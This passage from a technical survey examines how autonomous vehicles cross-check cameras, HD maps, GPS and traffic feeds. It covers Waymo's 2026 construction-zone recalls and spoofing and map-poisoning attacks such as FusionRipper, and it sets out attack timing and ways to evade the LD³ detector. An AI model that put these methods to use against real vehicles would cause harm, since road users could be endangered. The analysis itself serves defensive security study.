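An attack that changes the number on a speed-limit sign falls between hiding a sign and making a false one appear, and Wang and colleagues left tests of it to later work. They point out that the outcome depends on which reading the software keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to fool the camera from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work close to the sign, where the camera sees the digits best. For speed limits, using the reading taken nearest the sign looks like the safer choice, though a pattern designed for short range could still defeat it.

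### Closed lanes and Waymo's recalls

Road works change how a lane is used without changing its shape. A surveyed map still shows the lane as open, and only cones, signs or a message from the road authority indicate the change. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly had trouble with such changes in 2026 despite their sensors and maps, even though no attacker was involved.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the events that led to a recall. On 11 April, one robotaxi in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the vehicles responded to closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again,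 and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

A passenger on one of the May trips told a local station that the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The filing says the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It doesn't mention a map, so blaming an out-of-date one would be a guess. The second possible cause also suggests a different kind of fault. A vehicle that detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else has the right information and gives it too little weight. Another source reporting the same closure might not have changed that decision.

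The remedy included new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them, and it expanded remote assistance for vehicles that entered one. The filing describes the Phoenix zones as pre-planned. Telling vehicles about such zones in advance is a use of off-board data, though the filing does not specify the channel, and it helps only with closures that somebody announces.

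All driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the problem came back. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and a separate one over officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. California had barred Waymo from its freeways the week before, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

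California's motor-vehicle department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The department cited three that had entered construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, and one that had tried to get round a police car slowing traffic. Waymo attributed the recalled behaviour to unusual circumstances, and in these accounts neither Waymo nor the department attributed it to the map.

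These events show that a vehicle must at least sometimes trust its sensors over its map. If it detects a row of cones across a lane that the map shows as open, it has to treat the lane as closed. But cones are cheap and anyone can put them out, so software that accepts them more readily also makes it easier for a prankster to close a lane to robotaxis. A map cannot distinguish real road works from fake ones, because it shows neither. An authenticated notice from the road authority could, provided the authority publishes one for every closure.

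### Tampering with a stored map

Premise 4 also requires that nobody has altered the map. Survey vehicles record the road, software and human annotators turn the recordings into an HD map of lanes and signs, a server stores the map, and each vehicle downloads a copy. Someone could change the data at any of these stages. A doctored map affects every vehicle that downloads it, on whichever roads the attacker picks, and not just the cars that pass one doctored sign.

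Few experiments on corrupting maps have been published. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, say that attacks on maps used for prediction and planning have received relatively little attention. They cite one earlier study that altered map data to mislead software that predicts where other road users will go. The attack worked on digital data and would have required access to the company's servers, which is hard to get. The study therefore doesn't establish a success rate for attacks on a moving vehicle, and the danger has to be judged mostly from how maps are built and used.

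A digital signature protects the later stages. The map company signs the file with a secret key, and the vehicle checks the signature before using the file. If someone changed the file in transit or on the car, the check fails. The check can't detect a false entry that was in the data before the company signed it, because the signature proves only that the company issued the file.

The vehicle's own sensors can catch some false map entries, depending on what changed. If an attacker moves the lane markings in the map by a metre but leaves the kerbs and poles alone, the mismatch is visible when the localization software lines up its lidar data with the map, because the kerbs fit but the markings don't. If the attacker shifts everything by the same amount, the lidar data fits the map perfectly and the error appears only as a mismatch with the GPS position. This shared map error is the common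 cause in the worked example of Marzullo's algorithm, where lidar and camera outvoted the one correct source.

A changed speed limit leaves even less trace. Raising an entry from 50 to 80 moves no kerb or pole, so the localization software still finds a perfect match and places the vehicle correctly. Good localization is therefore no evidence that the rest of the map is correct. Only the camera can detect the change, by reading the sign. Here the camera checks the map, the reverse of the usual argument, and the European rule that favours numbered signs helps protect against a corrupted map. Where there is no numbered sign, as after a town boundary, nothing on the road shows that the limit is false.

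### Updates from other people's cars

Survey vehicles are expensive, so they revisit each road infrequently. Wijaya and colleagues describe the alternative that many researchers now favour. Ordinary cars record signs and lane markings as they drive, and a server combines the reports and sends the updated map back to the cars. This keeps the map fresher, which helps premise 4, but Wijaya and colleagues call high uncertainty the major drawback, because the cars' sensors vary in accuracy and record at different times.

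The usual remedy for uncertain reports is to wait until a majority agree, which works very well against scattered errors. Suppose the server changes a speed limit when at least three of five passing cars report the new value, and each car misreads a sign in the same way 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a false update is then about 0.1%.

Every car that passes a doctored sign sees the same alteration and reports what it read, so the errors are not scattered. If the alteration fools each car 30% of the time, a majority vote among five cars reduces the probability of accepting the false limit to 16%. If it fools each car 90% of the time, the vote raises that probability to 99%.

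Once the server accepts the false limit, a car whose camera reads 80 on the sign also finds 80 in the map, and a consistency check passes. The map is no longer an independent source, because its entry came from the sign it should be checking. It also spreads the error to cars whose cameras would have read the sign correctly. Lou and colleagues warn more generally that one flawed map uploaded to a shared map can mislead every vehicle that relies on the shared map, but they did not test this.

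The commercial tests suggest that a server collecting reports from many makes of car would provide a partial defence. In Wang's results, the two successful stop-sign attacks fooled only one of the two car models that read stop signs. The server would probably receive conflicting readings of such a sign, which would be a reason to send someone to check it. A maker that collects reports only from its own cars would get matching readings, because the cars all run the same software.

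Requiring 20 matching reports before changing the map also delays updates. On a road that four reporting cars use each hour, the delay is about five hours, long enough to miss much of a day's road works. A lower threshold keeps the map more current, but an attacker then needs to falsify fewer reports. Wijaya and colleagues mention proposals to recruit contributing vehicles according to trust. This would help against dishonest or invented contributors, which are also a problem for traffic services, but not against an altered sign that honest cars all photograph.

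Even so, a crowdsourced map has one advantage over the camera, because it draws on what other cars saw at other times. An image that someone projects onto the road for a few seconds will not be in the map, so the map remains a good check on brief attacks. It handles longer attacks badly, such as stickers that stay up for a month.

### Maps that the vehicle draws as it drives

Some vehicles no longer depend on a stored HD map. Instead, a neural network uses images from the cameras around the car to draw the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings on an overhead plan several times a second. Researchers call this online map construction. Lou and colleagues list Mobileye, the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto, and the map companies TomTom and Baidu Maps among those that have adopted it. A map made this way is never out of date, and the method works on roads that nobody has surveyed.

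It is no longer a map in the sense that the defence needs, though. If *I* stands for the camera images and *F* for the network, the live map is

*M* = *F*(*I*)

*M* is computed only from the images and what the network learned in training, so a live map adds no second observation of the road. If an attacker corrupts *I*, the object detector and the live map both use corrupted images. They may still disagree, since they are different networks or different parts of one, and that disagreement can reveal some errors.

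The networks also tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images when they are not. Lou and colleagues took 100 scenes from the nuScenes recordings in which one side of the road turned away while the other continued, as at a fork. With no interference, a network called VectorMapNet drew 60 of them as symmetric, and a stronger one, MapTR, drew about a third of them that way. The researchers attribute this to imbalanced training data, the networks' design and the way the networks represent road edges.

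An attacker can push the network towards this mistake by disturbing the camera's view of the edge that turns. Lou and colleagues did so with a bright light or a printed pattern at the roadside. They aimed either to remove the fork from the map, so that the road ran straight on, or to make the turn appear earlier than it really comes. They report that up to 44% of the scenes then had no route to the intended goal, and that as many as 27% of planned paths ran into a real road edge. Yet the overall accuracy of the maps fell by no more than 9.9%, because the score averages over every line in the scene and losing one important line barely changes it.

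On a test vehicle, the attack produced the intended error in five real scenes. A missing exit mostly makes the car miss its turn, while a turn drawn too early can take it off the road. Further training on asymmetric roads made the networks more accurate and weakened the attack.

In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended this work by studying why the attack often failed. They found some redundancy within the image. When an attacker disturbs the view of one road edge, the network can often recover the turn from another edge that is still visible. Disturbing both edges instead of one, with light that people hardly notice, raised the average share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 42% to 53% and the share of unsafe paths from 26% to 32%.

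Even on clean images, about a quarter of the goals were unreachable and roughly one path in eight was unsafe. The attack on two edges added 25 to 28 percentage points to the unreachable goals and 19 to 20 points to the unsafe paths. The scenes were deliberately difficult, but the error rates on clean images are still high for a source that is supposed to check another. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study had no knowledge of the network's internals and saw only its output for altered images. Hu and colleagues also reproduced both kinds of error on a test vehicle.

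In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used an image generator trained on driving scenes to search for changes that would mislead MapTR but pass as ordinary road conditions, such as shadows or wet patches. The road layout stayed the same, but MapTR missed 57.7% of the road edges it would otherwise have detected, which corrupted 96% of the planned paths. In a separate attack, false edges made the planner stop unnecessarily in 33% of cases.

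A common defence is to clean the image before the network analyses it. One such filter restored 81% of the road edges that a conventional attack had suppressed, but only 36% of those lost to the natural-looking changes, because it removes fine-grained noise rather than features such as shadows. The search required full access to the network, which is a strong assumption for a commercial system. The test on a real road was small and used rough hand-drawn copies of the patterns on a closed street. Wang, Song and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in unaltered recordings, which is more worrying for makers because a vehicle may meet them without an attacker.

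All three studies concern maps built from camera images. A live map that also used lidar would have a separate measurement of kerbs and barriers, but it would also have the weaknesses of fused networks already described. Comparing a live map with a stored one is more promising. Each can expose errors in the other, because the live map shows recent changes and a light at the roadside cannot alter the stored map. Even a basic navigation map, which is too coarse to steer by, lists the exits on a road, so it would reveal that one was missing from the live map, though not that one was drawn ten metres too early.

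## Satellite positioning: fusion against false signals

A vehicle can check its camera against a map only if it knows where it is on the map. That position estimate usually starts with GPS, which also needs checking. The standard protection against false GPS signals is to fuse GPS with lidar and inertial readings.

### What GPS adds to a camera

A camera can measure how far the vehicle is from the lane lines, but most lanes look alike, so the lines do not show which road the vehicle is on. Where reception is good, GPS gives the vehicle's position to within a few metres. The software can then look up the road, its speed limit and the traffic lights ahead.

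Once the software has matched its lidar data to the map, it can track the vehicle's position accurately for long stretches without GPS. Makers could use GPS only at the start of a trip, which would give an attacker fewer chances to interfere. But they would then lose the only common source that can reveal when the whole map has been shifted.

The software uses GPS only to select the map entry it compares with the camera's reading, so premise 3, that the sources report on the same fact, holds only indirectly here.

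### Why receivers accept false signals

Civilian GPS signals use a published format and, unlike a signed map file, carry no proof of origin. A receiver recognises each satellite by a known code, which anyone with suitable equipment can reproduce. The real signals are very weak when they reach the ground. An attacker transmits stronger imitations, and the receiver locks on to them and computes whatever position the attacker has chosen, as Shen and colleagues explain in their 2020 study. The false signals can also shift the receiver's clock.

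By 2020, researchers had spoofed satellite positioning on phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars. Shen and colleagues also cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. Earlier attacks on car navigation had targeted systems without a second source of absolute position, such as lidar matching. The algorithm that merges the readings determines whether fusion with such a source stops the attack.

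### The Kalman filter and its outlier test

A Kalman filter estimates the vehicle's position and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Shen and colleagues found 18 papers on fused localization at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used a Kalman filter. A full filter also tracks speed and orientation, but sideways position alone is enough to show how it works.

Let *x* be the estimated position and *P* its variance, which is the square of its typical error. The filter repeats these steps:

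1. **Prediction.** The inertial sensor measures a movement *m* since the last step, so the estimate becomes *x* + *m*. Because inertial readings contain errors, the filter also adds a fixed amount *Q* to the variance. Below, *x* and *P* stand for the values after this step.
2. **Outlier test.** A reading *z* arrives from GPS or lidar matching, with its own variance *R*. The filter calculates *χ*² = (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*), which compares the gap between reading and estimate with the gap that ordinary noise would produce. If the result exceeds 3.841, the filter discards the reading or uses only part of it.
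3. **Update.** The filter calculates the gain *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), moves the estimate to *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*) and reduces the variance to (1 − *K*)*P*.

The gain, *K*, is the share of the gap between the estimate and the reading that the filter closes. It ranges from near 0, when the estimate is much more certain than the reading and barely changes, to near 1, when the reading is much more certain and the estimate moves almost all the way to it.

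The threshold 3.841 is the square of 1.96. If all errors follow the normal distribution that the filter assumes, only 5% of genuine readings exceed it. A false reading passes if it lies within 1.96√(*P* + *R*) of the estimate, so the furthest that one accepted reading can move the estimate is

*K* × 1.96√(*P* + *R*) = 1.96*P* / √(*P* + *R*)

This is at most 1.96√*P*, or about twice the estimate's typical error. The outlier test therefore limits an attacker less tightly when the filter's position estimate is more uncertain.

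Suppose the vehicle's actual and estimated positions are both 0 metres, and GPS readings have a variance of 0.01 m², a typical error of 10 centimetres. The attacker sends the largest false reading that passes the test. A correct lidar reading follows, also with a variance of 0.01 m². For simplicity, the table leaves out the uncertainty that builds up between the two readings.

| | Certain estimate, *P* = 0.01 m² | Uncertain estimate, *P* = 0.25 m² |
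|---|---|---|
| Largest false reading that passes | 0.28 m | 1.0 m |
| Gain *K* | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Estimate moves by | 0.14 m | 0.96 m |
| Variance afterwards | 0.005 m² | 0.0096 m² |
| Largest gap allowed for the lidar reading | 0.24 m | 0.27 m |
| Correct lidar reading | Accepted | Rejected |

When the filter's position estimate has low uncertainty, a false reading causes only a small error, which lidar soon corrects. Five correct lidar readings in a row reduce the error from 14 centimetres to 4. When the uncertainty is high, the false reading moves the estimate by almost a metre and greatly reduces the uncertainty that the filter calculates. The correct lidar reading is then too far from the estimate, and the filter rejects it.

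The lidar position may itself be uncertain, for example because matching has been going badly. With a lidar variance of 0.25 m², the lidar reading would narrowly pass the test, but the filter would give it a weight of only 4% and move the estimate back by less than 4 centimetres. In both cases the false GPS reading largely determines the position, even though the fusion algorithm is working as designed.

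### How often this happens in real driving software

Shen and colleagues tested the localization software in Baidu's Apollo, which fuses GPS, lidar matching and inertial readings with a Kalman filter. The software's reported error in normal driving was 5.4 centimetres. They first searched for the false readings that would do the most damage in any ten-second stretch of driving, without considering how an attacker would find them.

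On an artificial recording without sensor noise, even these false GPS readings never moved the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres. Apollo processes five lidar positions for each GPS reading, so lidar corrected each small error before the next false reading arrived. On a real recording about four minutes long, fusion kept the shift below 50 centimetres in 71% of the attacks, and below the 89.5 centimetres that would take a car off a local road in 76%.

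In 14% of the ten-second stretches, however, the false readings moved the estimate by more than two metres. In all of these, the error grew exponentially and the filter eventually rejected the lidar positions as outliers, as in the right-hand column of the table. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's initial uncertainty was large, and about 12 times as high when lidar matching reported a large uncertainty. Inertial readings had no statistically significant effect.

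An attacker outside the vehicle cannot read these uncertainties, but can watch how the vehicle moves. The software steers to keep its estimated position in the middle of the lane, so if false GPS shifts the estimate to the right, the vehicle drifts to the left. FusionRipper, which Shen and colleagues designed, exploits this drift. The attack begins with a small, constant false offset, which the filter mostly ignores when it is confident in its estimate. When the vehicle visibly drifts, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly.

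The researchers tried FusionRipper on six recorded drives, four on local roads and two on highways, starting the attack at every possible moment. If the attacker had two minutes, at least 97% of the attempts on each drive moved the estimate far enough to take the vehicle off the road. The reported minimum for moving it far enough to put the vehicle in the oncoming lane was 91.3%, although the detailed results list one drive at 91.1%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

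These rates are consistent with the earlier finding that most ten-second attacks fail, because a patient attacker needs only one opportunity. In the first recording, 24% of the ten-second stretches allowed an off-road error. Two minutes contain twelve such stretches, and if they were independent, the probability that at least one would allow an off-road error would be 1 − 0.76¹², or 96%. The measured rate on that recording was 98%. Consecutive stretches are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows why a defence that works three-quarters of the time may offer little protection over a whole trip.

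Timing accounts for most of the success, as variants of the attack on the same recording show.

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant small offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Tests with random false readings alone would have made Apollo look secure.

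### What the high success rates assume

The 97% and 91.3% are best-case figures for the attacker. For every drive, Shen and colleagues tried 180 combinations of attack settings and reported the most successful one, which differed on each of the six drives. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance. When the researchers chose them by practising on some of the drives and used them on another, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. To choose settings this way on the road, an attacker would have to practise on vehicles of the same model.

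The attacker also has to follow the vehicle closely and track its position to within centimetres, perhaps from another automated vehicle. The attack tolerates some tracking error, since tripling the expected errors in the false positions still left success rates of 84.3% and 74.2% on the one recording tested.

The researchers replaced the GPS readings in recorded data and calculated where the vehicle would have gone, rather than transmitting false signals. When they added Apollo's steering software to the test, the success rates on one recording were almost unchanged, at 97.0% and 93.9%. In a driving simulator, a vehicle running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. These tests would not show whether a real receiver would resist the false signal or take time to lock on to it.

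Five of the six recordings had no suitable map for lidar matching, so the researchers gave the filter the vehicle's true position as its lidar reading. This simplification favoured the defence, but the attack still succeeded because the filter assigned the error-free positions an ordinary amount of uncertainty.

Apollo was the only production-grade system available for study. FusionRipper also succeeded in every attempt against two other Kalman filters, but these were so inaccurate that random false positions usually worked too. The findings are several years old, and companies such as Waymo do not publish their localization software, so outsiders cannot tell whether their vehicles share the weakness. The findings do disprove the general claim that GPS cannot control a fused position. Premise 1, that one corrupted source cannot determine the result, was true of Apollo most of the time but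 not always.

### When false GPS misleads an untouched camera

A false position can also affect software that does not use GPS directly. Some software, for example, searches for a traffic light only in the part of the image where the map and the vehicle's position predict it. Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, showed how this lets a GPS attack change what the vehicle detects, even when the camera works correctly and nobody has touched the traffic light.

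They used Apollo, which cuts the chosen region out of the image. One neural network finds traffic lights in it and another identifies their colours. If there are several lights, the software uses the one closest to the expected position. The region is larger than the light to allow for small errors in the map and the vehicle's position.

The simulated road had two junctions, with a red light at the nearer one and a green light at the further one. A sideways error in the vehicle's position moved the search region. If the error was small, the red light stayed inside the region and the vehicle stopped. Over a range of larger errors, the region contained only the green light, and the vehicle ran the red light. If the error was larger still, the region contained no light at all, and the vehicle stopped because the map listed a light that the software could not find. When the nearer light was green,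 this stop was needless and amounted to a denial of service.

Both attacks succeeded in every run at the best settings, but Tang and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. The red-light attack also depended on timing. If the false signal started too early, the vehicle could leave the road before the junction, and if it started too late, the vehicle had already decided to stop.

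The larger limitation is that Apollo was running in a GPS-only mode that it offers for vehicles without lidar. Fused localization would have resisted at least some of the false readings. Tang and colleagues suggest combining their attack with FusionRipper, but the two would be hard to combine. A FusionRipper attacker has to wait for a period when the fusion is weak and cannot control when it comes, while the traffic-light attack needs a particular error at a particular junction. Stopping a vehicle at a green light would be easier, because it takes only an error large enough to move the region off the lights.

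The experiment still shows that a camera, a map and GPS are not three independent sources of information about a traffic light. The camera software uses the map and GPS to choose which part of the image to examine, so corrupting GPS also corrupts the camera's result, which violates premise 2. The software could reduce this dependence by occasionally searching the whole image, or by comparing the light's apparent size with the size expected from its distance on the map, since a light at the next junction looks smaller. Searching the whole image, however, brings back the problem of deciding which of several visible lights applies to the vehicle.

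### Lane markings as a check on the fused position

An obvious way to catch a sideways error is to check the position estimate against the lane lines. If false GPS signals shift the estimate half a metre to the right, the vehicle steers half a metre to the left. The software then places the vehicle in the middle of the lane, but the camera will show that it is left of centre. In 2020, Shen and colleagues noted that Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware did not use it at all.

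Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built this check and named it LD³. Up to 20 times a second, it calculates the vehicle's distance from the lane centre in two ways, from the fused position with the map and from the camera. It then adds up large differences with

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*D*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ| − *b*)

where *D*ᵢ is the distance according to the fused position, *C*ᵢ is the distance according to the camera, and *b* is an allowance for normal disagreement. If *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, the system reports an attack. The researchers set *b* to 0.6 metres and *τ* to 0.1. A difference of 0.75 metres then triggers the alarm at once, a difference of 0.65 metres does so on the third reading, and a difference below 0.6 metres never does.

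On four recorded drives with 562 FusionRipper attacks, including driving on snow, LD³ detected every attack before the vehicle touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. But the researchers chose *b* and *τ* to work best on these same drives, so those results are optimistic. LD³ was equally successful on a separate night drive of about 25 kilometres, with 98 attacked sections and 98 normal ones. However, 25 kilometres without a false alarm cannot rule out a rate as high as one every eight kilometres or so, which would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the vehicle.

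A vehicle that brakes while steering by the false position keeps drifting, so detection alone was not enough. On one highway drive, more than 75% of the attacks still reached their goal this way even though LD³ had detected them. The full system therefore steers by both the fused position and the camera while the vehicle is stopping in its lane, and gives less weight to whichever source puts the vehicle further from the lane centre. With this method, every vehicle stopped inside its lane.

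The weighting also limits attacks on the lane detector. When Shen, Luo and colleagues fed in the errors caused by a published attack that uses patterns on the road surface, the vehicle drifted by at most 8 centimetres on average. They did not test simultaneous attacks on GPS and lane detection. They argued that an attacker could not know in advance where to place a pattern, because FusionRipper takes effect at unpredictable places. This argument is good for patterns fixed to the road but weaker for disturbances that an attacker can switch on at the right moment.

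An attacker who knows the threshold could keep the error just below it. The researchers calculated that this would allow a drift of 0.7 metres, or between 1.06 and 1.29 metres if the attacker could exploit a rare error in lane detection. They considered this safe because their attacker needed a drift of 1.3 metres on local roads, but that figure was based on the lane widths in their recordings. The 2020 study, which assumed narrow city lanes of 2.7 metres, put the off-road limit at 0.895 metres and found that a drift of 0.295 metres was enough to touch a lane line. On such roads, an attacker could stay below the alarm threshold and still cross the line. A lower threshold would help, but normal disagreement between the camera and the fused position reached almost 0.6 metres, so a threshold below that would cause false alarms.

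LD³ also has to switch off where there are no lane lines, as at most junctions. Of 1,813 FusionRipper attacks, only 15 reached their goal in such places. Those attackers had no reason to prefer junctions, so the share could rise once LD³ is in use, though future attackers would still have to wait for a weak period. The check does not measure errors along the road, and an error of exactly one lane width would leave both distances unchanged.

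Simulator runs with Apollo supported the results on recorded data, as did drives in a car park with a full-size test chassis running Autoware. Under attack, the chassis stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre with the defence but drifted more than two metres without it. The drives were slow, at no more than 4 metres per second, and the lane positions came from the map instead of a camera, so they tested a real vehicle's response but not its lane detection.

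### Checks based on the vehicle's motion

The Kalman filter already compares GPS with inertial readings, since it uses those readings to predict the vehicle's position. This exposes sudden jumps in the GPS position, but FusionRipper shows that it can miss an error that builds up slowly.

How slowly a false signal must shift the position to escape an inertial check depends on the quality of the accelerometer. To shift a position by *d* metres in *t* seconds, the signal has to imitate a sideways acceleration of at least 2*d*/*t*². A one-metre shift needs 0.02 m/s² if it takes 10 seconds, but only 0.002 m/s² if it takes 30. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² could expose the faster shift but not the slower one. An unmodelled road tilt of just 0.06 degrees also produces an error of 0.01 m/s², because it looks like sideways acceleration. FusionRipper shifts the position less evenly,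 mostly in the last few seconds, so an inertial check has a better chance of detecting it late in the attack.

A related method predicts the vehicle's movement from its steering and speed commands and compares the result with GPS. SAVIOR, one such defence, works well on drones and small ground robots, but did only slightly better than random guessing when Shen, Luo and colleagues adapted it to cars. Tyre friction, wind and banked roads make a car's movement hard to predict. On one drive with many curves, the prediction was wrong by an average of 1.08 metres after one second, which is more than the position error that would take a car off a narrow road. The attacks on drones had aimed for errors of around 50 metres, which are much easier to detect.

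This result concerns a motion model adapted from small robots, so it does not rule out better inertial checks for cars. An accurate inertial sensor can also help a vehicle stop safely after another check has detected the attack, because the sensor's drift stays small for a few seconds.

### Signals that prove where they come from

The receiver could detect a false signal before it reaches the fusion software. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so signals that all come from one direction are probably false, and a receiver with several antennas can detect this. It can also check for a sudden rise in signal strength. In 2020, Shen and colleagues judged that more advanced attackers could evade such methods. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022), which proposes a check based on roadside equipment, still called defence against GPS spoofing an open problem.

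Since then, the European Union's satellite system, Galileo, has launched Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which broadcasts cryptographic proof that Galileo's navigation data are genuine. According to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU agency responsible for Galileo's services, public tests began in November 2021 and the initial service started on 24 July 2025.

Each Galileo satellite sends a short tag calculated from its navigation data and a secret key. It broadcasts the key only later, when nobody can use it to forge the earlier message. The receiver checks that the key belongs to the official series, then recalculates the tag from the data it received. If the tags match, the data came from Galileo. Because the keys become public, a car does not need to store a secret that someone could extract.

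This protects the data but not the signals' arrival times, and a delay of ten billionths of a second changes the calculated distance to a satellite by 3 metres. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with altered delays can change the calculated position without altering the data or tags. Shen and colleagues raised this objection to cryptographic authentication in 2020. EUSPA acknowledges in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming, though it makes spoofing significantly harder. In particular, an attacker can no longer simply invent the satellites' data.

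A further Galileo service is meant to authenticate the distance measurement as well. It encrypts the code that receivers use to time one of Galileo's signals, so an attacker cannot generate that code in advance. Receivers obtain encrypted samples of the code beforehand and can decrypt them once OSNMA publishes the matching key. *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2025) reports that internal tests began on 3 December 2025 and that encryption across all Galileo satellites was planned for 2026. In August 2026, the Centre was still announcing what the service would provide.

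In both services, the receiver has to wait for a key before it can confirm a signal. A vehicle cannot wait that long before every steering correction, so it would have to use readings provisionally and withdraw them if the check failed. By then the Kalman filter would already have merged the false readings into its estimate. The software would need to keep earlier estimates and recalculate from the last confirmed one, or rely on lidar until the check was complete. The length of the delay matters because successful FusionRipper attacks took about half a minute on average.

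Authentication also protects only vehicles whose receivers use it. Inside GNSS (2026) reported that attention had moved from launching OSNMA to getting manufacturers to adopt it, with updated guidance for receiver makers. Many receivers combine Galileo with GPS, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says a future version will also supply authentication information for GPS navigation data. Until then, if a receiver switches to unauthenticated GPS whenever Galileo is unavailable, an attacker can get round the check simply by jamming Galileo and imitating GPS. A safer receiver would mark positions based on unauthenticated GPS as unconfirmed.

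The fusion software must then handle that mark correctly. Raising the variance *R* that the Kalman filter assumes for unconfirmed readings lowers their weight but also widens the outlier test. With *P* = 0.25 m², raising *R* from 0.01 to 1 m² reduces the gain from 0.96 to 0.20, but a false reading up to 2.2 metres from the predicted position then passes the test and can move the estimate by 0.44 metres. To benefit fully from authentication, the filter would have to keep the test narrow for unconfirmed readings, or leave them out while lidar matching is working well.

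## Traffic feeds and messages from vehicles and roadside equipment

Stored maps go out of date, and GPS supplies only a position. Live data from traffic feeds and V2X messages could fill some of these gaps. Live data is useful for checking a sensor reading only if it concerns the same fact (premise 3) and is itself sound (premise 4).

### What live data can confirm

| Fact | Traffic feed | V2X message |
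|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | A weak hint from average speeds | Yes, if the road authority transmits it |
| Closed lane or road | A hint, or a user's report | Yes, if the road authority transmits it |
| Colour of a traffic light | No | Yes, at junctions with a transmitter |
| Obstacle ahead | No | Only if another vehicle or a roadside sensor detects it |

A traffic feed is too slow and too coarse to help with braking. In one experiment, an artificial jam took five minutes to appear on the navigation app Waze. A car at 50 km/h covers more than four kilometres in that time.

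Average speeds do contain some information about the limit. In the earlier example, the camera read 80 where the map listed 50, and a genuine increase was ten times as likely as a chance misreading. Suppose a feed now shows traffic averaging 48 km/h. If traffic is that slow 10% of the time where the limit is 80, and 80% of the time where it is 50, the odds become

(10 × 0.1) : (1 × 0.8) = 1 : 0.8

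The probability that the limit really is 80 falls from 91% to 56%. That drop justifies caution but does not establish whether the limit is 80. The feed may also depend on the sign. If some of the cars that supply it obey the doctored sign, the average speed rises and supports the false limit.

A message from a traffic light is much better evidence because it concerns the same light the camera observes. However, the message gives the colour the junction's controller has selected, so it will not reveal a failed lamp. The vehicle also needs its position and a map to work out which of several lights applies to its lane. If either is wrong, the software may compare a red light seen by the camera with a message about another lane's green light.

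### How phones become a traffic jam

Google Maps and Waze, which Google bought in 2013, estimate traffic speeds from the GPS positions that phones send. Waze reroutes drivers when it estimates that a detour would be faster. Waze users can also report accidents, hazards and closures.

The service receives an account name and a series of positions. It cannot directly check whether the phone is in a car, or whether there is a phone at all. This allows a Sybil attack, in which one party floods a service with fake participants.

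How much damage the invented participants do depends on how the service combines conflicting speeds. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who are not the team that tested sign reading in commercial cars, worked this out for Waze in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) and an expanded version, *Ghost Riders* (2018). They sent a slow group and a fast group of invented cars along the same road and found that the displayed speed fitted

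*S* = (*S*ₗ*N*ₗ + *S*ₐ*N*ₛ) / (*N*ₗ + *N*ₛ)

where *N*ₗ and *N*ₛ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, *S*ₗ is the speed of the larger group and *S*ₐ is the average speed of all the cars.

If three real cars travel at 60 mph and one fake car reports 20 mph, the plain average is 50 mph but the formula gives 57.5. With three fake cars and one real one at the same speeds, the average is 30 mph and the formula gives 22.5. The formula therefore reduces the effect of a single false report but increases the effect of false reports when they are the majority, as majority voting does for map updates. Waze may have changed the formula since.

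### Invented phones and a handcart of real ones

The first demonstration came in 2014 from the Technion, a university in Haifa. *Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how 15 automated accounts, each running the real Waze app on a simulated phone, made a false traffic jam appear on the campus roads. Waze displayed the jam for about 20 minutes after the accounts stopped moving. It also replaced a recommended route of 1.5 km and three minutes with one of 1.6 km and four minutes.

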